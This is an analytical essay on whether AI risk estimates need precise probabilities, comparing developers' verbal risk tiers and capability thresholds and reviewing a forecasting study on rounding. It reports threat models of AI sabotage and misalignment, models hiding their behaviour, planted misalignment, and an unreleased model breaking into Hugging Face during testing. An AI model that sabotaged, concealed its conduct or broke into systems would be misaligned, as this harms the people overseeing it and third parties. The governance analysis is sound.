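# How precise risk probabilities need to be for AI governance decisions

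## Probability, precision and risk tiers: the background

AI developers mostly publish their assessments of the danger their models pose in a few words or ordered levels, such as "very low", "high" or "critical". Few give a probability, though some older industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Whether decisions about AI need anything close to that precision, and whether the evidence could support it, depends partly on forecasting and decision theory and partly on how much anyone knows about rare harms from AI.

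In August 2026 the developer Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell from these labels whether the estimated probability doubled, rose a hundredfold, or hardly moved while the company became less sure of it. The last possibility is closer to the account in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old assessment. The labels also don't show whether the change calls for more safeguards, a delay or nothing at all.

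### Probability and risk

Some probabilities are based on records of past events. An insurer can count how many houses of a certain kind burned down in the past ten years and set a premium accordingly. Nobody can do this for a one-off event like "an AI model helps cause a catastrophe before 2030". A probability for such an event expresses a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the event given the evidence they have. Someone whose probability is 10 percent should think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Degrees of belief also have to follow the same arithmetic as frequencies, such as the rule that the probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 100 percent. A bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks such rules a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

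Two people with different evidence can assign different probabilities to the same event without either having made a mistake. But they need to be talking about the same event, and with AI this is often the harder part. "A 5 percent chance of serious harm" means little until someone says how much harm, over what period and compared with what. The comparison matters because the risk can be marginal, meaning what a system adds to the risk that would exist without it, or absolute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out to address both. Its marginal figure is the risk from the company's systems beyond that from other developers' systems, and its absolute figure is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A model could easily have low marginal risk and high absolute risk if its rivals are just as dangerous.

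Koessler and colleagues use "risk" to mean probability combined with severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Many people would still want to treat the two differently, and regulators who limit fatalities usually set a separate maximum probability for each of several death tolls.

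Multiplying probability by harm also allows some comparisons between risks when no absolute probability is known. One of Anthropic's threat models in the February report concerns sabotage, in which an AI model misuses its access to an organization's systems and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company reasons that if models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe risks themselves. This ratio is enough to rank sabotage among the company's priorities, but not to decide how much money or delay a precaution against it is worth, because that depends on the absolute size of the catastrophe risks.

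### Fineness, accuracy and confidence

People who call an estimate "precise" may mean that it is specific, accurate, or based on good evidence. An estimate can have any one of these qualities without the others, and much of the disagreement about numbers in AI risk comes from confusing them.

Fineness is a property of the statement alone, so a forecaster can write "37.42 percent" without knowing anything about the subject. An estimate of "37 percent" is finer than "between 30 and 50 percent", which is finer than "unlikely". A scale with five equal levels divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into five intervals, or bins. Coarsening means replacing a probability with the bin it falls in, or with that bin's midpoint. On the five-level scale, forecasts of 1 percent and 19 percent both become 10 percent, the midpoint of the lowest bin. This discards knowledge only if the forecaster could really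 tell those two cases apart.

Accuracy is how well forecasts match what happens, and it has two main parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

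Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "40 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days. A second forecaster says "70 percent" on 50 mornings, and it rains on 35 of those days, then says "10 percent" on the other 50, and it rains on 5. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more useful to someone planning a picnic.

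The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual way to summarize such a record in one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Over the hundred days above, the forecaster who never varies averages 0.24 and the discriminating colleague 0.15. If the colleague had said 90 and 30 percent instead, they would have separated wet days from dry ones just as well, but every forecast would have been 20 points too high and the average would have worsened to 0.19.

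A little algebra explains these numbers. If an event's chance is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for reporting f instead of p. It is zero only when the two are equal, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Because the difference is squared, small misstatements add little to the penalty. Rounding a true 60 percent to 50 percent adds 0.01.

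The Brier score barely penalizes large proportional errors in the probabilities of rare events. Stating a one-in-a-thousand chance as one in a hundred is a tenfold error but adds only 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. If the event is a catastrophe, the same error overstates the expected harm tenfold. A finding that some amount of rounding barely affects Brier scores is therefore, by itself, little evidence about whether the rounding is harmless for decisions about disasters.

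That leaves confidence, or how well founded a probability is, as distinct from how high it is. Consider an ordinary coin and a coin that someone has bent in an unknown direction by an unknown amount. A sensible person might give 50 percent to heads on the next toss of either. The difference appears when evidence comes in. After ten heads in a row, the probability for the ordinary coin should stay close to 50 percent. For the bent one, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start, the rule that Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century gives 11/12, or about 92 percent. Confidence of this kind is a matter of how far new evidence ought to move the estimate, and a single number does not convey it. (Defenders of imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a set or range of probabilities, hold that with thin evidence a single number is the wrong kind of answer.)

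AI risk assessments sometimes state the level of risk separately from the confidence in that estimate. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It rated the risk from automated research and development, where AI models might speed up technical progress dangerously, as "very low". METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this second rating. That objection is about confidence, and the risk could still have been very low.

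A verdict can also stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described itself as less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability. A developer that can express risk only on a verbal scale must either leave such a change out of the verdict or move up a level, and readers will probably take the higher level to mean a higher probability.

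### Safety frameworks, tiers and thresholds

The verdicts feed into decisions through safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing their AI models and responding when danger passes a set level. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to the text of the promise quoted by Koessler and colleagues, a company can define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors.

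A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories for risks or models, usually named in words, such as Anthropic's "very low". One threshold on a scale creates two tiers, and two thresholds create three, as in British nuclear regulation. There, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle common to many industries. It typically means that operators keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

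The middle tier here is very wide, with an upper edge a hundred times its lower one, but both edges are exact. Coarse tiers can have precise boundaries, and when an inspector puts a plant in the middle tier, another inspector can check that judgment. A rule such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low" has no exact boundary. Koessler and colleagues give it as an example of a qualitative threshold and add that regulators seem to use such thresholds very rarely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. "Low", with no further definition, would have trouble meeting that standard.

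The nuclear limits are risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a harm of a stated size. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for AI in which the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage of size X with the help of an AI system may rise by at most Y percentage points. This template limits marginal risk, because Y is the permitted increase in probability.

Most safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Anthropic has a threshold for AI research, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes as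 "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

Developers prefer capability thresholds largely because testing for capabilities is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. Aviation regulators have long records and well-understood ways for an aircraft to fail, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and AI has neither. But capability is only one part of risk. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, the risk of deaths also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies choosing capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely it was to do so. Thresholds chosen that way may be too strict, and may unintentionally correspond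 to quite different levels of risk for, say, cyberattacks and persuasion.

A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk from it stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether readers are alarmed might depend on which of these two findings they see.

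Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are easily confused because the terms are used loosely. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by what models could do. Writers have used the same phrase for the boundaries between risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, which also do not rest on stated probabilities and severities. The two kinds of threshold can work together. A regulator or company can first set an acceptable probability of some harm, then map the ways a model might contribute to it, and use that map to estimate the level of capability at which the probability would exceed the limit. The capability threshold then stands in for a risk threshold, and it can be no more reliable than that estimate.

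How precise a risk estimate has to be, and how precisely people should state it, depends on three questions. The first is whether a more precise number carries information that a coarse tier would lose, which researchers have tested using forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. The second is whether any such information can change what a developer or regulator should do. The third is whether estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to state that precisely, given how few past disasters there are to check them against.

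## The words and tiers now used for AI risk

Most of the scales that developers and lawmakers use for AI risk run from something like "low" to something like "critical", but they grade different things, and hardly any attach a probability to a tier. Anthropic's verdicts cover both probability and severity. The levels in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly describe what a model can do. California's law on advanced AI defines the size of a harm in numbers but describes its likelihood in adjectives.

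### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic has used much the same vocabulary since October 2025, when it called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low, but not completely negligible" in a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, it chose "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It moved to "low" in August.

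Anthropic thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview, but not enough to move it to the next tier, so it kept the same tier and added the increase as a qualification. Readers learned that the risk had risen, but not by how much. If "very low" meant anything below one in a thousand, say, the risk could have gone from one in a million to one in two thousand, a 500-fold increase, without leaving the tier.

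In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic used three phrases to rate the risk from four threat models. It rated sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons by people with limited resources. It rated automated research and development "very low", and novel chemical and biological weapons low with substantial uncertainty. Presumably the company thought automated research less risky than sabotage, but it is unclear whether it thought the risk negligible. In the same summary, it concluded that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", so "low" there includes "very low", whereas in August "low" was the tier above "very low".

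Anthropic discusses both the likelihood and the magnitude of each threat before giving an overall rating, so the rating is some mixture of the two, and exactly what it measures is less clear. The magnitudes vary widely. The company reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and it worries that novel weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. If the ratings stand for expected harm, "low" for a catastrophe a hundred times worse means a probability a hundred times smaller. If they stand for probability alone, "low" means the same probability regardless of the death toll.

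The order of the February ratings doesn't show what they measure. Anthropic rated novel weapons higher than known ones, even though it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give useful help with novel weapons and, in its discussion of known ones, credited the model with high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. The ratings could rank probability, since the company had more safeguards in place against known weapons. They could also rank expected harm, or Anthropic could have counted its own uncertainty as risk.

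These ratings are part of Anthropic's case for continuing its work. The company wrote that, given the low risks, it believed its development and deployment of AI to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test needs some quantity for both the risks and the benefits, but the summary gives no probability, or range of probabilities, for any of the ratings.

The August report defines varieties of misalignment, but the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey".

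Anthropic is much more exact about capabilities than about likelihood. One of its tests measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that arose inside the company and were since solved by its staff. As thezvi reports, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and the released Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent. It also puts figures on the scenario it fears most, in which AI research accelerates itself and produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. That range spans seven powers of ten, but readers can at least see how wide it is. On likelihood, Anthropic wrote only that impacts of the size it worries about are "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly everything people do in research.

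### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

In August, Anthropic replaced the sabotage threat model with one called "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and gave it a formal structure. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior, after subtracting whatever its safeguards would prevent. It then split the main part of this risk by kind of misalignment and broke each piece into three factors:

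risk = sum over kinds of (probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm unmitigated).

Anthropic argued for a small total by rating the pieces in words:

- *Known misalignment* is any form that the company has reason to think exists. Its probability is high, since Anthropic has seen examples, but the company rated the expected harm as "low" and thought catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated".
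- *Unknown severe pervasive misalignment* would appear across a broad range of situations. Anthropic called it "very unlikely", and thought the harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it did exist.
- *Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment* would appear only in particular situations, which testers might miss. Anthropic rated the expected harm as "low", with less confidence than it had about the pervasive kind, and the harm as "likely to be mitigated".

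The decomposition is useful because critics can identify which claim they reject. For instance, thezvi rejects the claim that the company would probably mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, arguing that people can't do much about a problem they haven't noticed.

The ratings don't fit the formula very well, though. "Very unlikely" is a probability, while "expected harm is low" may already combine a probability with a severity. "Likely to be mitigated" is the chance that safeguards work, but the formula needs the share of harm that remains. The two are equivalent only if safeguards stop a harm either completely or not at all. Nobody can multiply these words, so Anthropic must have reached the total by judgment. As thezvi puts it, the breakdown is an accounting identity, which would be fine if anyone could measure the terms.

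It is also unclear how the smaller claims combine to support the larger ones. Anthropic gave four arguments for judging pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Two supported a judgment of "unlikely", and the other two supported "somewhat unlikely", either for pervasive misalignment itself or for one way it might arise. Several modest arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds to a fifth would together cut them by a factor of 625, whereas four versions of the same argument would cut them only by a factor of five. Anthropic's arguments are partly independent. The company acknowledged that many of its claims would fail together if models are better at hiding what they do than it thinks.

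Anthropic considered the risk "very low" if the claims were taken at face value. But it settled on "low", both "in an abundance of caution" and because its uncertainty had increased. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The move from "very low" to "low" merges probability with confidence and has at least two possible meanings.

The first is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that Anthropic's argument, if sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw in the argument, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 100. The overall probability is then

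0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about one in 900. Doubt about the argument has raised the probability almost elevenfold, and nearly all the risk now comes from the case where the argument fails. If Anthropic reasoned like this, "low" is simply its best estimate and there is nothing especially cautious about it.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have kept the same best estimate and added a safety margin. The phrase "abundance of caution" suggests this, as does the company's remark that its arguments probably still supported the old rating.

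thezvi found a further difficulty. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where someone plants the fault on purpose, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if engineered misalignment counts toward the overall risk, the overall risk could never have been "very low". Anthropic might answer that "very low" applied only to misalignment that arises naturally, or that it uses "low" more loosely for a single claim than for a final verdict. With even rough numbers, anyone could check. thezvi would personally lean toward "medium", but thinks that even someone persuaded by all of the company's claims should stop at "low", because the whole way of modeling the problem could be wrong.

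In the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating of a risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company disclosed in the same chapter that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered many contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. By Anthropic's revised account, the risk was already "low" in February, though someone comparing the labels in the two reports would think it had risen since then.

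### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these verdicts and agreed with some for reasons other than Anthropic's. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage assessment for Opus 4.6, and METR accepted the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help.

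Automated research was more contentious. Anthropic had based its "very low" rating largely on a survey of 16 members of its own staff, and in May 2026 METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that Anthropic was too narrow in considering only whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, because AI might speed research up a great deal before reaching that point.

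The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the verdict if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. They accepted it because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR and Anthropic therefore both settled on "very low", but for different reasons. Anyone who followed only the labels would have missed the review's most useful finding, that Anthropic's method could easily have produced "very low" for a model that didn't warrant it.

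Some reviewers of the August report could see more than others. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

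For automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. The reviewers were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the risk was low. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

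Much of that hidden evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. A vague word is less of a problem when the evidence accompanies it, because readers can form their own estimate. Outsiders could not see this evidence, so they depended on what METR and Anthropic meant by "low".

### Tiers in other frameworks and in law

In its risk reports, Anthropic judges the risk of existing models, whereas safety frameworks set their levels in advance. Examples of these frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework. Two public documents now shape what goes into them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and California's SB 53 is a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework.

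| Document | Levels | What they grade | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports (2026) | "Very low", "low" | Probability and severity mixed, sometimes with confidence | For capability tests, not for the verdicts |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | "High", "Critical" | Capability | For severity: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for each type of risk | Capability, defined partly by the expected harm | No probabilities |
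| Meta's framework (February 2025) | "Moderate", "high", "critical" | Capability, judged by how far a model helps bring about a given disaster | No probabilities |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Each company sets its own | Capability, with estimates of risk as an optional extra | Optional |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A single category, "catastrophic risk" | Severity in numbers, likelihood in words | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

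Under OpenAI's two levels, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. Before OpenAI releases a "High" model, its safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The company gives a figure for severe harm and describes the capability levels, but it says only "sufficiently" where one would expect a probability.

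In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, may have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Around the same time, another unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began requiring a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need.

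Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical capabilities. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance that the model had reached the "Critical" level. This probability is different from the chance of a disaster and probably easier to estimate, but OpenAI's levels don't include it. A model is either at "Critical" or below it, so the company had to decide for itself how much doubt was enough to act on.

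Google DeepMind comes closest to building risk into its capability levels. Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm. Expected harm depends on probability, so deciding whether a model has reached this level requires some judgment about probability, even if nobody writes it down. Meta ranks a model by how much it would help someone carry out one of a set of disaster scenarios. A "critical" model would uniquely enable someone to do so, a "high" one would help significantly but not enough, and a "moderate" one would do neither. The word "uniquely" makes this a scale of marginal risk, because Meta's model would rank lower if a rival's model already offered the same help.

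Anthropic grades safeguards using its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In February it kept Opus 4.6 under the stronger ASL-3 protections and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. It gave a single verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for both models. A higher ASL therefore doesn't mean a higher remaining risk. If the extra safeguards work well, the more capable model might be safer.

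Companies can also change their thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi thinks the new versions are more specific, but worries that the weapons threshold is now too narrow, because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. thezvi also expects that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in some harmless-looking way would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. The same developer would probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hadn't. If so, developers rely heavily on an unwritten judgment about risk for decisions that the tiers are supposed to determine.

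The EU Code asks companies to define tiers for each systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Companies may add estimates of risk to the definitions. Separately, they have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the Code lets them choose the format, so a company can comply in full without publishing a numerical probability. The estimate can be a one-word score such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages set against a range of damages in euros.

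SB 53 is an especially clear example of a law that gives numbers for harm but not for likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above the limits in the table, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. A court could count 51 victims, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a one-in-10,000 chance of 51 victims is "material".

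"Catastrophic" also means different things in these documents. Anthropic notes that it uses the word in its plain meaning, not in any legal sense, and that it addresses SB 53 in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's limit but fall far below OpenAI's, and far short of the global disasters that Anthropic's verdicts cover. Any event that kills thousands also kills more than 50, so for the same type of incident, passing California's limit must be at least as likely as passing OpenAI's, and is probably much more likely. The risk of catastrophe could therefore be "very low" in Anthropic's sense but considerable in California's.

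In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of the twelve would still have scored only 52 percent. One of the most widespread failings was that almost no company had stated its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept, as a quantity. The scores measure written commitments, and a company with a poor document could in principle have careful engineers. But without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether the company has promised to avoid a given risk.

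### Why developers use words

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker explained why the company had published a "risk report" on Claude Opus 4 and not a "safety case". The speaker said that in other fields a safety case usually implies rigorous methods backed by "decades of experience with frequency statistics", and that AI safety "is not there yet". Anthropic chose the weaker term to avoid suggesting more assurance than it had.

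Anthropic's staff also disagree about the probabilities for automated research. The company wrote in August that these were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", in a passage that thezvi quotes. In February it had described the threat model for novel weapons as "inherently uncertain".

An incident at OpenAI over the summer gives some support to this modesty. The company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that the lesson he drew was that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". If developers can be this wrong about capabilities they can test directly, they have good reason to doubt any probability they give for a disaster that has never happened.

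All this is a reason not to write "0.37 percent", but a much weaker reason not to define the words. Anyone who calls a risk "very low" has already judged its probability, and they don't need accident statistics to decide that the phrase means "below one in a thousand". The lack of consensus may be a bigger obstacle to defining the words, because undefined words let people sign the same report without agreeing. Two employees who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 500 and one in 100,000 could both accept "low" without finding out that their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

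## What rounding does to the accuracy of forecasts

Besides hiding disagreements, a word like "low" loses information if people can tell apart the probabilities it covers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this claim on 888,328 forecasts of world events. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider bin and measured how much accuracy fell.

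"Returns to precision" are the accuracy gained by stating forecasts more precisely. Average returns were positive for every group of forecasters on every scale tested. The main exception was at the bottom of the probability range, where most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe would fall.

### The tournament and the rounding test

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. IARPA asked, for example, whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, and whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter. Volunteers entered probabilities online and could revise them until the question closed. Friedman and colleagues kept only the yes-or-no questions and the people who had made at least 25 predictions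 in a year, which left 380 questions and 1,832 people.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and some to a one-hour forecasting course that covered topics like base rates and common biases. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters", and they generally remained more accurate than the others in later years.

The coarse scales came from American intelligence reports. Phrases like "we judge" imply only that a claim is probably true, so they divide the probability range into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three if confidence is read as probability, and many analysts seem to use the two interchangeably. An older official vocabulary has seven phrases, each covering an equal share of the range. The 2015 version also has seven bins, but the first and last are each only about five percentage points wide.

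On the three-bin scale, forecasts of 70, 80 and 99 percent all become 83.3 percent. Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast this way and recalculated the Brier scores. The rounding penalty is the percentage by which a score rose. If a group's average score on a question goes from 0.16 to 0.20, the penalty is 25 percent. They calculated one penalty per question for each group, because thousands of forecasts about the same event are not independent evidence.

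Rounding to a coarse scale could have made forecasts more accurate, because people are often overconfident and rounding pulls the most extreme forecasts back toward the middle. Some intelligence officials had made a related argument for vague wording, which was that numbers make analysts' judgments look more rigorous than they are.

### How much accuracy the coarse scales cost

The table gives the mean rounding penalty across questions, with the median in brackets.

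| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Official 2015 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
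| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

For forecasters as a whole, two or three bins are clearly too few, but seven keep nearly all the accuracy. A penalty of 0.7 percent on a score of 0.153 is about 0.001, which a forecaster would expect to lose by misreporting a belief by three percentage points. The loss is small but common. An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), reports that the official scale reduced accuracy on 72 percent of the first 288 questions.

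Rounding to two bins can't have raised the superforecasters' average Brier score by 562 percent, so that figure doesn't mean they became more than six times less accurate. If they had been on the wrong side of every question, the worst possible score after rounding to 25 or 75 percent would be 0.75², or 0.5625. That is only about 505 percent above their original average of 0.093.

The figure is so high because it is an average of percentages, which a few questions with tiny original scores can dominate. If a superforecaster gives 2 percent to something that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625, a penalty of more than 15,000 percent. The medians better represent a typical question, and they still show a large loss with two or three bins and a moderate one with seven.

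Penalties should shrink quickly as bins get narrower. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and their forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width w. Rounding adds the squared distance from each forecast to the midpoint, and this averages

w²/12.

The formula gives a penalty of 0.0208 with two bins, 0.0093 with three and 0.0017 with seven. Doubling the number of bins removes three quarters of the remaining penalty. The real forecasts weren't spread evenly (19 percent were exactly 0 or 100 percent), but the penalties for the whole group fell at roughly the rate the formula implies. By this measure, using more than ten or twenty equal bins gains little.

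The placement of the bin edges also matters. Both official vocabularies have seven bins, but the superforecasters' mean penalty was 40.4 percent with equal bins and only 6.1 percent with the 2015 scale, whose end bins are narrower. The narrower bins separate forecasts of 0 to 5 percent from the rest of the range, and good forecasters made many of their most informative forecasts there. The bins elsewhere are wider, so the 2015 scale could reduce the average loss and still make forecasts slightly worse on most questions.

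Rounding to midpoints may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using words, because someone who reads that an event is "remote" will probably imagine a chance nearer to zero than to the middle of the bin. Friedman and colleagues therefore also rounded forecasts to the average forecast within each bin. In the 2015 draft, this reduced the penalty for most groups but left statistically significant losses. An author who uses a verbal tier can thus recover some of the lost accuracy by publishing the typical probability behind it, but the differences within the tier are still lost.

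### How many bins forecasters can use

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much precision each question could support by rounding its forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on, until the median loss of accuracy from rounding was no longer statistically greater than zero. Questions supported 6.1 bins on average, and 42 percent supported more than seven. Neither a question's region nor its topic predicted this number well.

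They did the same for each person and found that the average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins. Ordinary forecasters could use far fewer. The simplest of the team's statistical models implies about 3.6 bins for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. A seven-phrase scale is therefore not obviously too coarse for one ordinary person, though it loses some accuracy across a large group.

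These counts are probably too low, because the procedure stops when a loss becomes too small to detect, which can happen well before the loss disappears. Smaller losses were detectable for people who answered more questions, because they provided more data. Friedman and colleagues found that these people could use more bins, but the study couldn't separate the benefit of practice from the effect of having more data.

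Accuracy was another strong predictor of how many bins a forecaster could use. Forecasters whose Brier scores were one standard deviation better could use about 1.6 to 1.8 more bins. The one-hour course added roughly 0.65 of a bin, and working in a team added about half a bin. The project assigned both at random, so the course and the teamwork probably caused these gains.

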